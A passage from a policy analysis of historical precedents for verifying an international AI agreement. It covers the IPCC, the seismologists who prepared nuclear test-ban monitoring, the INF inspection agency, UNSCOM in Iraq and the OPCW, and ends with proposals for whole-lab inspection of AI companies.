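The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the usual example of a scientific body that led to a treaty. Governments set it up in 1988, it published its first assessment in 1990, and countries signed the UN climate convention in 1992. The assessment helped negotiators start from a shared account of the problem. Like the AI panel, the IPCC reviews existing research and has no inspectors.

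The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has never verified compliance with the UN climate convention. Countries report their own greenhouse gas emissions, and teams of experts coordinated by the convention's secretariat review the reports. Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, those reviews have to be non-intrusive and non-punitive. An AI treaty between rivals would need much tougher checks, because a secret training run might suddenly give a country a military advantage, which emissions do not.

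The IPCC made one direct contribution to checking by writing the guidelines that countries use to calculate their emissions. In the simplest method, a country multiplies an activity, such as the tonnes of coal it burned, by a standard factor for the emissions per tonne. Countries with better data can use more detailed methods. Without common factors, two countries could burn the same coal and report different emissions. Standard assumptions about chip performance would make reports about training runs comparable in the same way, and the IPCC guidelines are probably the best precedent for a working group of the AI panel.

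The IPCC's process would be too slow for AI. Representatives of 195 governments approve the summary of each major report line by line, and the whole cycle takes five to seven years, according to Pouget and colleagues. The AI panel's next annual report is due for the Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* web page. A working group could publish a first set of counting rules by then if it started soon. But finding out whether inspectors could apply the rules would require trials with real equipment, like those an international group of seismologists ran for the nuclear test ban.

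## The scientists who prepared nuclear test-ban verification

The Group of Scientific Experts began designing a system to detect secret nuclear tests in 1976, twenty years before governments adopted a treaty banning all nuclear tests. It is probably the best precedent for people who want to start work on AI verification now.

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed in 1963 to stop nuclear testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they had no satisfactory way to check a ban on them, according to *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban* (Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna). Seismometers thousands of kilometers away can record an underground explosion, but they also record earthquakes and quarry blasts. At a conference in Geneva in 1958, experts had discussed a network of about 170 stations, which would have left some events unexplained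 and required inspectors to visit the sites. The Soviet side expected about 20 such events a year and the American side about 100, according to *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025). This disagreement was political as well as scientific, because each unexplained event could have brought foreign inspectors into a country.

Console represented Italy in the group, and Frode Ringdal was its scientific secretary for all twenty years. The fullest accounts of the group therefore come from people with reason to be proud of it, though the group wrote frankly in its own reports about what went wrong.

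### Starting without a treaty

After another meeting of experts in Geneva in July 1973, two young researchers at Sweden's defense research institute, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, concluded that occasional meetings would never produce a working system. Sweden proposed a standing group, and the Geneva forum now called the Conference on Disarmament created it on 22 July 1976.

Console lists experts from 27 countries at the first four sessions, including the United States, Britain, India, Pakistan and both German states. The Soviet Union missed the first session but joined within a year. China is not on the list, although it was still testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Chinese experts were attending by March 1986, according to a progress report from the Conference on Disarmament (1986). The network of AI safety institutes also lacks China, but this precedent offers the network little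 support, because the Group of Scientific Experts included the Soviet Union, the rival that mattered most to the United States.

Governments asked the group to specify a global network of seismic stations, a fast way to send their data, and centers to process it. They did not ask it to negotiate. *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2017), published by VERTIC, a London nonprofit that works on verification, points out that expert groups of this kind study a subject and make recommendations but have no mandate to write a treaty. The group dealt only with seismology, so it did not design ways to detect radioactivity or sound. Its 1979 mandate referred to measures that states might take in the future under a treaty, so it did not commit any state to signing one.

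Members disagreed about how far they could keep politics out of the group's work. In March 1986, some delegations argued that this work was "organically linked" with progress toward a treaty, while others replied that such matters were outside the group's technical responsibilities. The progress report recorded both views and proposed dates for the next session.

The group met about twice a year, usually for a week or two. Members wrote papers, and Ringdal combined them into reports that everyone had to accept. By August 1977 they had reached consensus on first drafts of the remaining chapters of their first report, according to Basham's *Report of the fourth meeting of the Ad Hoc Group* (1977), which the Canadian government kept confidential at the time. Later the group set up five study groups with two leaders each, and three of the five had one leader from a NATO country and one from the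 Soviet bloc. In its report on its first big test, the group put national findings in appendices that did not need everyone's agreement, so members could publish awkward results without holding up the main report.

The first report, in March 1978, proposed a network of more than 50 stations and divided their data into two levels. Stations would routinely send Level I data, a short description of each signal that included details such as its arrival time, frequency and strength. Level II data were mainly the full recordings, which a station would send only if another participant asked about a particular event. The division kept the volume of data manageable. It probably also made the system easier for states to accept, since they did not have to hand over everything their instruments recorded.

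The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union held separate talks on a test ban from 1977 to 1980 but failed to agree, and there was no prospect of a treaty for most of the following decade. The group kept meeting after those talks stopped. VERTIC exaggerates in calling it the only ongoing multilateral dialogue on disarmament during the Cold War, because the same Geneva conference was negotiating a ban on chemical weapons from 1980. Dahlman, who became the group's chairman in 1983, thought its long mandate kept the work focused and its link to an official conference helped governments justify spending on stations and tests.

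### The first test, 1984

The group ran its first full test from 15 October to 14 December 1984, with 75 stations in 37 countries. The stations sent only Level I data, mostly over the World Meteorological Organization's telecommunication network, which normally carried weather reports. Centers in Moscow, Stockholm and Washington used the data to work out the time, location and size of each seismic event.

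The group reported many problems in the Conference on Disarmament's *Quatrième rapport à la Conférence du désarmement du Groupe spécial d'experts scientifiques* (1986). About a quarter of the data never reached any of the centers. On average, 89% of the data from stations in the northern hemisphere reached at least one center, but only 44% from the southern hemisphere did. The group had planned a fourth center in Lima, but there was too little time to prepare, and the lines to Peru could not carry the traffic. About 30% of the messages that arrived were duplicates, and one message arrived 24 times.

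The three centers then produced different lists of events. Each had received a slightly different set of messages, and some centers left out data from countries that had joined late. They didn't try to reconcile their lists until the last two weeks. Forty years later, three AI safety institutes had a similar problem when they tested the same model and each got a different score.

Analysts also had problems that better communications would not have solved. They could not always tell a small local earthquake from an industrial explosion, and some were unsure what the instructions meant by a "local" event. Repetitive events also created a lot of work, such as the 1,044 eruptions of Mount Erebus that the station at Scott Base in Antarctica recorded during the test.

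The group recommended clearer definitions, weekly reports on message traffic and digital recorders that met common standards. It also wanted a better procedure for requesting missing data and at least six weeks, instead of two, to set up communications before another exchange.

Missing data could be even more serious for AI. Suppose a verifier monitors 100,000 chips through automatic logs and loses a quarter of the logs. If the host could choose when the gaps occurred, they would add up to 29 days in less than four months, long enough for a training run of 10^26 operations on the chips in the earlier example.

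### The second test, 1991

The group's prospects improved when Soviet policy changed. Until the mid-1980s the Soviet Union and its allies had wanted to move in small steps, and Soviet experts had stayed away from technical workshops outside Geneva for many years. In July 1986, the year after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power, the Soviet ambassador suggested using digital recordings much more. Chinese experts visited NORSAR, the Norwegian seismic research center that Ringdal directed, in September 1986, and Soviet experts visited in May 1987.

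The group agreed in 1987 to hold a second large test, this time with both levels of data, according to its later report to the Conference on Disarmament. In 1989 it also published a new design for the whole system that took account of advances in computing and communications since 1978.

The second test ran from 22 April to 9 June 1991 with 60 stations in 34 countries. There were slightly fewer stations than in 1984, but they sent far more data because high-speed links could now carry full recordings. Console puts the flow at 3.1 megabytes a day in 1991, compared with 36 gigabytes a day in the present system. Centers in Moscow, Stockholm, Canberra and Arlington, Virginia, analyzed the data and took turns merging the four lists of events into one.

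Having several centers meant that neither superpower had to rely on the other's analysis, but the test convinced the group that the final system should have only one. It also showed that the software was not good enough for a larger test. When many stations report signals on the same day, the software has to work out which signals came from the same event. Older programs started from a guessed location and searched for signals that fitted it. NORSAR had developed a method that laid a grid over the map, continuously added up the evidence at every point, and declared an event when enough detections matched one of the points. An American contractor extended the method to the whole globe.

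### The third test, 1995 to 2000

By the time the third test began regular operation in January 1995, governments were negotiating a test-ban treaty. The Soviet Union had declared a halt to its nuclear tests in 1990, and the United States and Britain had followed in 1992. Members of the group presented their plans to the negotiators in March 1994, early in the talks. *GSETT 3* (1994), a paper from that June, called the third test an unprecedented global effort to try out the system under "operationally realistic" conditions.

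Primary stations sent data continuously to a single center in Arlington. Auxiliary stations sent recordings when the center asked for them, which helped it locate events more precisely. The plan called for 58 primary and 93 auxiliary stations. When the center closed in early 2000, 60 countries were contributing data from 43 primary and 90 auxiliary stations.

The center had about 50 full-time staff and cost the United States an estimated $30 million a year, or about $150 million over five years. About ten scientists from other countries worked there for periods during the test, including NORSAR's chief analyst, who later spent seven years at the permanent data center in Vienna.

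The test continued after the treaty opened for signature in September 1996, while a preparatory commission built the permanent system. The United States then donated the software to the commission. States therefore had a working seismic center from the second year of the negotiations until construction of the permanent system was well under way.

### What the treaty took over

The treaty's monitoring system has 321 stations, 170 of them seismic. Negotiators based the list of 50 primary seismic stations largely on those in the third test. They asked the group to propose the 120 auxiliary stations and made only slight changes to its list. They also adopted the group's concept of an international data center. Many of the group's members later worked for the commission or represented their countries there.

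Another expert group planned the other 151 stations. The negotiators formed it toward the end of 1994, under the British scientist Peter Marshall, because a complete ban also had to cover explosions in the air and the oceans. The group settled on 80 stations to detect radioactive particles and gases, 60 to detect very low-frequency sound in the air and 11 to detect sound waves in the ocean. Although states had shared little knowledge of these technologies and the experts first had to agree on what each could achieve, they finished in less than two years.

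The speed of this work counts against the idea that verification always needs decades of preparation. However, Marshall's experts included many of the seismologists, and they could add their stations to a system that already had a data center and procedures for exchanging data. Choosing a network for a treaty is also easier than getting it to work. Their speed suggests that a predecessor can help with tasks outside its own specialty, but also that negotiators do not need a tested version of every method before they sign.

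The group could not settle the political questions in advance, such as who would judge whether a state had cheated. Negotiators gave that job to the member states. The data center in Vienna lists events and marks those that look natural, but does not accuse any state of cheating. An on-site inspection needs at least 30 votes in the 51-member executive council, and no inspection can take place until the treaty is in force.

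### Agreement on methods without agreement on policy

The best argument for the group as a precedent is that scientists from rival states agreed on how to measure before their governments agreed on what to ban. When political conditions improved, negotiators didn't have to start from competing American and Soviet designs. Ringdal and colleagues also credit the trust that had built up among members, who settled most questions about the third test without much argument.

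But the group did not bring about the treaty. It had published a basic design by 1978, and governments did not start negotiating the final treaty until 1994. Ringdal and colleagues themselves say that the end of the Cold War and the halts in testing helped make talks possible. An AI group could also finish its work many years before a government wants it.

The US Senate still rejected the treaty in October 1999. According to a 2013 article by Corden, one reason was doubt about whether the tested system's inspectors and sensors could catch cheating. Senators also worried about keeping American weapons reliable without tests, and a seismic network could not have helped with that.

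The treaty still isn't in force because 44 named countries must all ratify it first. Corden listed eight that had not: the United States, China, India, Pakistan, Egypt, Iran, Israel and North Korea. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, making nine. Thirty years after the treaty opened for signature, the body that runs the monitoring system is still a preparatory commission. The system nevertheless detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017, so it gives states useful measurements even though the treaty's inspections can't be used until it is in force.

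The twenty years are a poor guide to how long an AI group would need. The first two tests lasted only 110 days in total. The scientists spent much of the remaining time waiting for better computers, faster communications and a change of policy in Moscow. A well-funded AI group could start with good computers and fast communications, but it might still have to wait for a change of policy.

### A harmless reason to share data

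Seismologists wanted one another's data whether or not there was a test ban. Earthquakes cross borders, and a country that sent in its readings got better earthquake information in return. Console reports that bulletins from the third test markedly improved the work of an American and an international earthquake information center. Governments could take part without admitting that they were preparing for arms control.

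The data were never entirely harmless, though, as Soviet caution before 1986 and a later Russian decision showed. From 1992, a seismic station at Apatity, in northwestern Russia, sent its recordings to NORSAR. In 2020, Russian authorities banned sending such recordings to foreign organizations, and the exchange stopped that September.

AI developers also have some harmless reasons to cooperate. Data center operators everywhere want to know why chips fail, how to save electricity and how to prevent model theft. A joint project on any of these could produce common log formats and give engineers from rival countries a reason to meet. But detailed logs might reveal how a company trains its models, so companies have much more to lose from sharing them than a seismic observatory has from sharing earthquake readings.

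AI training is also harder to monitor from abroad than nuclear testing. In December 1988, two seismic arrays in Norway automatically detected a Soviet test in Kazakhstan with a yield of only 0.2 kilotons. This required no access to Soviet territory. An AI training run sends no comparable signal across a border, so most of the monitoring equipment would have to be inside the data center.

VERTIC faced a similar problem when it explored creating a new group of scientific experts for nuclear disarmament. The group would have to study warheads, materials and facilities, some of them highly secret. Participants at workshops in Vienna and Pretoria in April 2017 concluded that the group would first need to define disarmament verification. They still favored joint research, despite poor political conditions at the time. Disarmament verification is closer to AI verification than seismic monitoring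 is. Like AI inspectors, disarmament inspectors need to learn something about an object without learning its secrets.

### A joint trial for data centers

The AI equivalent of the group's tests would be a joint trial of data-center monitoring. Several countries, including the United States and China, could each set aside 1,000 chips for 61 days, the length of the 1984 test. Each cluster could perform about 2 × 10^24 operations, or 2% of a cap of 10^26. That would be enough to train a modest model that everyone could inspect afterward.

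The hosts would send daily summaries of how many chips were running, how much power they used and how many operations they performed. If something looked odd, an analysis center could ask for the full log, as the seismologists asked for full recordings. Centers in two or three countries would analyze the same data separately and then compare their conclusions. The first trial would probably go badly, and its purpose would be to find out why.

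The trial would also need deliberate cheating because, unlike an earthquake, a government running a secret training job would try to avoid detection. A referee could tell some hosts to disguise a forbidden run as ordinary customer traffic, or to make their logs fail at convenient moments. The analysts would then have to find the cheating, and the organizers could publish how often the analysts missed it or accused an honest host.

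A joint US-Soviet experiment in 1988 offers a simpler model for the United States and China. American officials had suspected that some Soviet tests exceeded an agreed limit of 150 kilotons. Geology was part of the problem. Seismic waves travel more efficiently through the old, stable rock of Kazakhstan than through the rock of Nevada, so Soviet explosions looked larger than they were. Each country let the other install instruments at its test site for one explosion, and Ringdal and colleagues say that the controversy over yields then disappeared. The United States and China could similarly measure a training run together to settle what share of its maximum speed a chip achieves in practice.

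Some of the group's conditions hold today. A trial would not commit anyone to a treaty, so an American government that opposes global governance of AI but accepts work on common measurement may find it easier to join. The UN's scientific panel could host the discussions, although it has no equipment or mandate to run experiments. Universities and national laboratories own large enough clusters for the first trial, so it would not need permission from the leading AI companies.

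AI verification also lacks other conditions that the test-ban group had. The United States had spent about $450 million on research into detecting nuclear explosions by 1970, before the group existed. Nobody has made a comparable public investment in verification hardware for AI. The group also had official experts who returned year after year with their governments' support, while most American and Chinese specialists in AI verification have no such assignment. The two governments could change this fairly cheaply, before deciding whether they want a treaty, by each naming a small team and lending it a computing cluster.

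## Inspection bodies assembled in months

The seismologists worked for twenty years before governments adopted a test-ban treaty, but other inspectors have had only months to prepare. The United States created its On-Site Inspection Agency in January 1988, and the agency's inspectors were counting missiles at Soviet bases that July. The UN Special Commission on Iraq (UNSCOM), which grew out of a Security Council resolution of April 1991, began its inspections in June. Both bodies started with almost no staff, but their inspectors already knew most of what they needed, and governments lent them aircraft and intelligence that had taken decades to build up. This reliance on earlier work limits how far advocates of AI inspections can cite the missile case as evidence that an inspectorate can wait until there is an agreement to check.

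### Soviet missile bases, 1988

On 8 December 1987, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. The United States and the Soviet Union had to destroy about 2,700 missiles within three years, and each could send inspectors to the other's bases. The dates below come from the On-Site Inspection Agency's 1993 official history.

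| Date | Event | Days after signature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 December 1987 | The White House gives a military task force its instructions | −7 |
| 8 December 1987 | Reagan and Gorbachev sign the treaty | 0 |
| 15 January 1988 | Reagan orders the Pentagon to create an inspection agency | 38 |
| 8 February 1988 | The first 42 staff report for work | 62 |
| 7 April 1988 | Practice inspections begin at American bases | 121 |
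| 1 June 1988 | The treaty enters into force | 176 |
| 1 July 1988 | The first American team lands in Moscow | 206 |
| 29 August 1988 | Both sides finish their first round of inspections | 265 |

The lead time was therefore just under seven months from signature, or less than five from the staff's first day at work. The shorter figure excludes the work of the ten-person task force, which had started planning before the treaty was signed. The first inspection began at 00:01 GMT on 2 July at a missile base in Rechitsa, in what is now Belarus, and the team leader declared it complete eight hours later.

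The agency's first task was to check the Soviet Union's declared inventory of 1,846 missiles and 825 launchers. Teams of ten had 60 days to visit 130 sites in the Soviet Union, East Germany and Czechoslovakia. They had up to 24 hours at each site to count the missiles and compare their size and weight with figures in the treaty documents. Another group of up to 30 inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk, east of Moscow, and watched its gates around the clock. By August, inspectors were also watching the Soviet Union destroy missiles, as the agency's first director, Roland Lajoie, recalls in *The INF Treaty*.

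### What the Pentagon already had

General Eugene Daniel, who led the task force, recalled that it had "no people for a new agency, no structure". It chose the Defense Department to provide them because it thought only a department of that size, with 3.3 million people and a budget of $293 billion, could have an inspectorate ready within 90 days. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency specialized in such treaties but had 188 employees and a budget of $29 million. Early estimates were that the inspectorate would need up to 400 people and more than $120 million a year, according to the copy of the history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists.

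This precedent weakens the case for turning the office with the most relevant expertise into the inspectorate. Like the disarmament agency, the American AI institute has expertise in the subject but very few staff. In 1988 the specialists still mattered, and one of them became the new agency's principal deputy director.

The Pentagon could order experienced people to report for work. The first staff included officers who had served in American missile units or as military attachés in Moscow, as well as Russian linguists. Some had helped negotiate the treaty. Lajoie had been an attaché in Moscow himself and spoke Russian. He knew there was no time for a full training program, so he chose the 20 team leaders himself. "If I picked good people, I could just rely on their judgment," he said. Most of them had at least 15 years' service.

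Transport was difficult to arrange because the treaty gave the host country nine hours to get inspectors to a site once they had named it, and commercial flights were too slow. Leasing aircraft would have cost more than $50 million a year. In April, the Air Force's transport command agreed to fly the inspectors.

The agency also inherited a lot of earlier thinking about inspections. *An Assessment of the Utility of On-Site Inspection for INF Treaty Verification* (Baker, Hart and Doherty, 1983) sets out an inspection system for two types of Soviet missile that the treaty later banned. It was written for the Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency, with help from analysts who studied satellite images for the CIA and military intelligence. It also lists field tests of inspection methods that the US government ran between 1963 and 1970. It mainly concludes that inspectors should supplement national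 technical means (a state's own tools for watching others, such as satellites). A host can restrict what inspectors see on the ground much more easily than what satellites see.

A 1986 agreement among 35 countries had already provided a little practice by letting officers inspect one another's large military exercises at short notice. *A New Treaty, A New Agency*, the history's opening chapter, reports only five such inspections in 1987, one of them American.

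### Rules, rehearsals and one late machine

The treaty text saved the agency a lot of time. Negotiations had begun in 1981, and by the end of 1987 the two governments had agreed on the size of the teams, the length of each visit and the sites they could enter. They had also exchanged coordinates, site diagrams and photographs of each type of missile. If the treaty had required only "effective inspections", these details would still have had to be settled later.

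Even so, American and Soviet delegations had to meet three times after the signing, between March and May 1988, to resolve more than a hundred practical questions, from aircraft call signs to whether an inspector could carry a flashlight. Some disagreements were more serious, and the Senate put off its final debate until the two governments had clarified nine points in writing.

The agency rehearsed at all 31 American sites listed in the treaty, with some of its own staff playing the Soviet inspectors. Two senior officers wanted to postpone because some team leaders were not available, but Lajoie insisted on starting on 7 April. Robert Yablonski, one of the escorts, said that making mistakes in these rehearsals had helped "immeasurably". The Soviet Union ran similar exercises at its own bases. Governments could rehearse AI inspections before they have any agreement, because they need no foreign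 permission to practice at a data center in their own country.

The agency was still badly short of people, and staff commonly worked 60 to 70 hours a week in the spring of 1988. In a law published by GovInfo, Congress later found that the treaty was putting "severe stress" on the available personnel and called for a database of Americans with the technical or language skills to serve as inspectors. A similar database of chip engineers would be cheap to maintain.

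New equipment took much longer to put in place than inspectors did. The United States wanted to X-ray missile canisters as they left the Votkinsk factory, because the factory was still assembling a permitted missile with one stage that looked like a stage of a banned one. Inspectors were at the gates in July 1988, but the two governments did not sign a full set of monitoring procedures until December 1989. The X-ray machine came into use in early 1990, about two years after the treaty was signed.

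The missile treaty also had no international inspectorate. American and Soviet officers inspected each other's bases, and the two governments discussed disputes in a joint commission, so they did not need to recruit neutral staff or agree on a director. A treaty between the United States and China could work the same way, in which case most of the preparation would take place inside the two governments.

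Later treaties could build on the agency. Harahan reports in *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* that the agency grew to 760 people between 1991 and 1994, as the United States signed agreements on long-range nuclear weapons, observation flights and chemical weapons.

### Iraq, 1991

After the Gulf War, Security Council Resolution 687 required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its ballistic missiles with ranges over 150 km. No international body then inspected chemical weapons, biological weapons or missiles. UNSCOM had to find these weapons and oversee their destruction. The IAEA had the same job for the nuclear program, with UNSCOM's help. Most of the dates in this timeline are from the United Nations' *UNSCOM* chronology.

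| Date | Event | Days after resolution |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 1991 | The Security Council adopts resolution 687 | 0 |
| 6 April 1991 | Iraq accepts it | 3 |
| 18 April 1991 | Iraq makes its first declaration of weapons | 15 |
| 19 April 1991 | The Council accepts the plan for UNSCOM | 16 |
| 14 May 1991 | An agreement on inspectors' rights takes effect | 41 |
| 9 June 1991 | UNSCOM begins its first chemical inspection | 67 |
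| 30 June 1991 | UNSCOM begins its first missile inspection | 88 |
| 2 August 1991 | The first biological team is at work in Iraq | 121 |

UNSCOM, a new organization, began inspecting nine and a half weeks after the resolution and a little over seven weeks after the Council accepted the plan. The IAEA, a standing organization with decades of experience, started less than four weeks earlier, in mid-May, almost as soon as the agreement on inspectors' rights took effect. Even the IAEA did not necessarily know where to look, since it had inspected in Iraq for years before the war without discovering the secret part of the country's nuclear program.

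UNSCOM had no more than a dozen officers and experts at its New York headquarters in its first months, according to the *Compendium of Iraq's Proscribed Weapons Programmes* (2007) by UNMOVIC, the commission that later replaced it. This small staff was enough because governments lent UNSCOM nearly all its inspectors. The inspectors came from the governments' defense laboratories and from their delegations in Geneva, where diplomats were still negotiating the chemical weapons ban. Some of these governments had already held mock inspections to prepare for that treaty. UNSCOM could also learn from IAEA inspections and from the UN's investigations of chemical attacks during the Iran–Iraq war.

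The borrowed inspectors trained in Bahrain for a few days to a week and then flew to Iraq. They first listed the weapons Iraq had declared, often working in bombed buildings with unexploded shells and leaking chemicals. UNSCOM had written only general plans in advance, so the first teams worked out detailed procedures as they went, which later teams copied.

In *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment*, Tucker (1996), who served as an UNSCOM inspector, describes a period of "experimental chaos". He reports that until August the UN flew its teams in a barely airworthy plane leased from Romania's national airline. Germany then provided military transport aircraft. The United States lent a U-2 spy plane, which began photographing Iraq for UNSCOM in September.

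UNSCOM spent $25–30 million a year in cash, and governments contributed people and equipment worth about twice as much, according to the United Nations, so the full cost was probably $75–90 million a year. By the end of 1999, more than a thousand people from over 40 countries had served on its teams.

Intelligence also mattered because Iraq's declarations were incomplete and often false. UNSCOM sent them to about 60 governments for comment, and some replied with information about sites that Iraq had left out. American analysts had been unable to explain some large, saucer-shaped objects in aerial photographs. In June 1991 a nuclear team learned from a human source that the objects were magnets for enriching uranium.

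Inspectors had the right to go anywhere in Iraq without notice, interview people, copy documents and take samples. Iraq rejected these terms at first and accepted them only after the Council applied heavy pressure, including an implied threat of force. Even then, Iraqis fired shots in June to stop a nuclear team from photographing trucks, and in September they held another team in a parking lot for four days.

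### What UNSCOM's haste cost

Many people at the UN expected UNSCOM's work in Iraq to take about a year, but UNSCOM spent more than seven years there. Iraqi deception was the main reason, though the way UNSCOM had been put together also made the work harder.

Most UNSCOM inspectors took part in only one or two missions, and seconded staff initially stayed for between a few months and a year. By 1993 UNSCOM had realized that staff needed to stay longer, since they could not spot a false statement about a weapons program without knowing the program's history. Laboratory work had gaps too. Sometimes only one country's laboratory analyzed a sample, and UNSCOM usually kept no reference samples, so it had nothing left to retest when Iraq disputed the results.

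The borrowed staff and intelligence also damaged UNSCOM's reputation for independence. In *Observations and Lessons Learned*, the compendium's closing chapter, UNMOVIC reports a strong perception that the United States, and perhaps Britain, had too much influence over UNSCOM. Iraq accused the inspectors of spying and expelled the Americans among them in 1997. An AI inspectorate that borrowed its experts from American companies would face the same accusation from China and find it hard to answer.

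Iraq's biological weapons program took UNSCOM the longest to uncover. It is also the most relevant to AI, because much of the equipment could make either weapons or ordinary products, just as a data center can run either permitted or forbidden work. Iraq said in April 1991 that it had no such program. One of its plants, Al Hakam, supposedly made animal feed and a bacterial pesticide. Inspectors noticed that the plant's dryer could produce particles too fine to settle on crops but about the right size to lodge in human lungs. This suggested that Iraq had built Al Hakam to make weapons, as documents later confirmed. UNSCOM was ready to inspect in about two months, but it took more than four years to learn the program's full scope. Iraq admitted it only in August 1995, after the general who had run its military industries defected.

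The Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC in December 1999. The new commission hired its own staff, trained them in advance and kept a roster of inspectors from more than 50 countries. Iraq kept it out for almost three years. But after the Council adopted a tougher resolution on 8 November 2002, UNMOVIC's inspectors were at work in Iraq within 19 days.

### Chemical weapons, from The Hague to Damascus

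The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) took far longer to set up, at more than four years. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature on 13 January 1993, and a preparatory commission began work in The Hague the next month. The OPCW opened when the convention entered into force on 29 April 1997.

Those four years are a poor measure of how long it takes to build an inspectorate. The negotiators had ruled out entry into force before January 1995, so that the commission would have at least two years to prepare. After that, the convention had to wait for 65 ratifications, which it reached on 31 October 1996, and then another 180 days. The commission used the time to write procedures, choose equipment and train inspectors, but it left some disputed questions to the new organization.

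The chemical ban was also harder to prepare for than the missile ban. About 130 countries signed it within three days, and its inspectors would have to visit ordinary chemical plants as well as military depots. Plant owners worried about commercial secrets, as data center owners do now.

Once the OPCW existed, it could move quickly. On 21 August 2013 a sarin attack killed large numbers of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. The United States threatened to bomb Syria, but on 14 September it agreed with Russia on a plan to eliminate Syria's chemical weapons. The OPCW's executive council and the UN Security Council both approved the plan on 27 September, and a joint OPCW and UN team reached Damascus on 1 October. Syrian workers began destroying equipment under the team's supervision on 6 October, and by the end of the month they had disabled Syria's declared production equipment. The last of about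 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals left Syria in June 2014.

The OPCW had been inspecting for 16 years by then, and some of its experts had been in Damascus in August as part of a UN investigation. It had never done this work during a civil war, so it needed the UN's help with security and transport. As in Iraq, the inspectors arrived quickly but did not get a full account. Syria had left weapons activities out of its declaration, and the OPCW spent years trying to fill the gaps.

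Syria is good evidence for having a permanent inspectorate once there is a treaty, but weaker evidence for starting one beforehand. By 2013 the OPCW had legal powers, tested rules and years of practice at real sites. A network or panel that spends the years before an AI treaty on research will have little of this when the treaty is agreed.

### Which of these conditions an AI agreement would share

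The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty had two main parties, the United States and the Soviet Union, although their missiles were based in nine countries. An AI agreement between the United States and China could be similar. It would have to cover American and Chinese computing in other countries, but the Pentagon dealt with that problem in 1988 by briefing its allies and sending escorts to their bases. A treaty that began with a hundred members would probably resemble the Chemical Weapons Convention more closely and take years to enter into force.

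Chips are countable, but there are far more of them than there were missiles, so inspectors could check a random sample. Suppose sales records place 100,000 chips in a data center, and the owner has secretly moved 1,000 of them. If inspectors pick 300 chips at random from the records and look for them, they have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of finding at least one missing. At ten minutes per chip, a team of ten would need five hours, which is comparable to the eight hours at Rechitsa. This requires no new technology, but it would not reveal smuggled chips that were never in the records.

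The United States and China would have to agree to inspections, as the superpowers did in the 1987 INF Treaty, because nobody is going to impose them as the Security Council did on Iraq. The missiles that inspectors counted in 1988 were due to be destroyed, so neither side lost much by showing them. Frontier data centers would stay in use, and they contain some of the most valuable secrets either country has. The Soviet factory at Votkinsk is a closer comparison because it was still producing missiles, and the treaty kept inspectors outside its gates.

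Money should not be a problem if the two governments care enough to sign an agreement. An inspectorate that cost $120 million a year in 1988 would cost perhaps $330 million now, which is small compared with either country's military budget or the AI industry's spending. The armed forces also have aircraft, satellite analysts and linguists, but far fewer people who understand frontier models. The Pentagon could reassign a missile officer in a week in 1988, but it has no such power over an engineer at Nvidia, so governments would have to hire these specialists or borrow them from the companies under inspection. The shortage of specialists looks like the biggest obstacle to repeating a fast start, and recruiting them early would probably help most.

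If the two governments wrote detailed access rules into the agreement, they could plausibly have teams counting chips at large declared data centers within six or seven months of signing. Checking what those chips are used for would take longer. The X-ray machine at Votkinsk used familiar technology at a single factory, and it still arrived about a year and a half after the inspectors. Verification hardware for data centers would have to be developed, tested by both sides and installed at many more sites.

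## Proposals to create an AI inspectorate only when states agree

Advocates of a fast start would give human inspectors extensive access to AI companies. They think the inspectors could then check how chips are used as well as count them, so governments could begin before the verification hardware is ready. This would remove one of the main reasons for having an organization prepare in advance.

### Inspectors inside the companies

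The boldest version is "whole-lab inspection". *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposed it eight days after the July letter from AI company employees. Choussat and Khoja work at the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, and credit its director, Dan Hendrycks, with the premise.

The United States and China would each have inspectors working inside the other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could walk around offices and data centers, examine equipment and question employees. They would also have read-only access to code, internal messages, work logs and records of what the chips were running, so they could not change anything or start a computing job.

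Suppose the agreement restricted the use of AI to automate AI research. The inspectors would start with the jobs using the most compute and find out whether each was an attempt to make models more capable. They could also check how long AI agents worked without supervision and how much of the company's compute went to its own agents instead of its customers. If a job looked suspicious, they could read its code, see who had submitted it, read what that person's colleagues had written about it and interview them. A company that wanted to hide the job would have to keep the code, the records and the employees' answers consistent.

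Choussat and Khoja would use the same access to limit post-training, the later stage of training that improves a model at particular kinds of work. Inspectors could check which skills the training data targeted and test the model before and after. Governments might allow training that made a model safer or better at medicine, but forbid training that made it more capable in general.

The proposal needs no new technology because companies already keep most of these records. They log experiments to track compute and preserve their research. According to Choussat and Khoja, most companies also record employees' screens and keystrokes, partly to produce training data. The inspectors would mainly need accounts on existing systems.

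The inspectors would also need help reading a large company's logs and messages, which are far more than a few dozen people can get through. Choussat and Khoja suggest that inspectors either direct the company's own AI agents to search for violations or use outside AI systems that they trust. The company's agents seem a poor choice when the company is the suspect. An outside system would be better, but the host would have to let a rival's AI read its most valuable files.

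Governments would also check chip sales records, satellite images and electricity data to find hidden AI projects. Chinese chipmakers, as well as Nvidia and TSMC, would have to open their records to inspection.

Inspections would reveal each country's trade secrets to the other. Choussat and Khoja accept this drawback because they think states can steal most of these secrets anyway. Researchers change jobs, publish their work and discuss breakthroughs on company message boards. A foreign government can also bribe or coerce an employee or break into the network. Choussat and Khoja expect that a country racing ahead would soon find its methods in its rival's hands, so inspections would formalize much of the leaking that already happens.

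They do not oppose research on better tools. They think joint inspection could work on its own for many years, and the two governments could develop more sophisticated methods in that time.

### Inspections with today's tools

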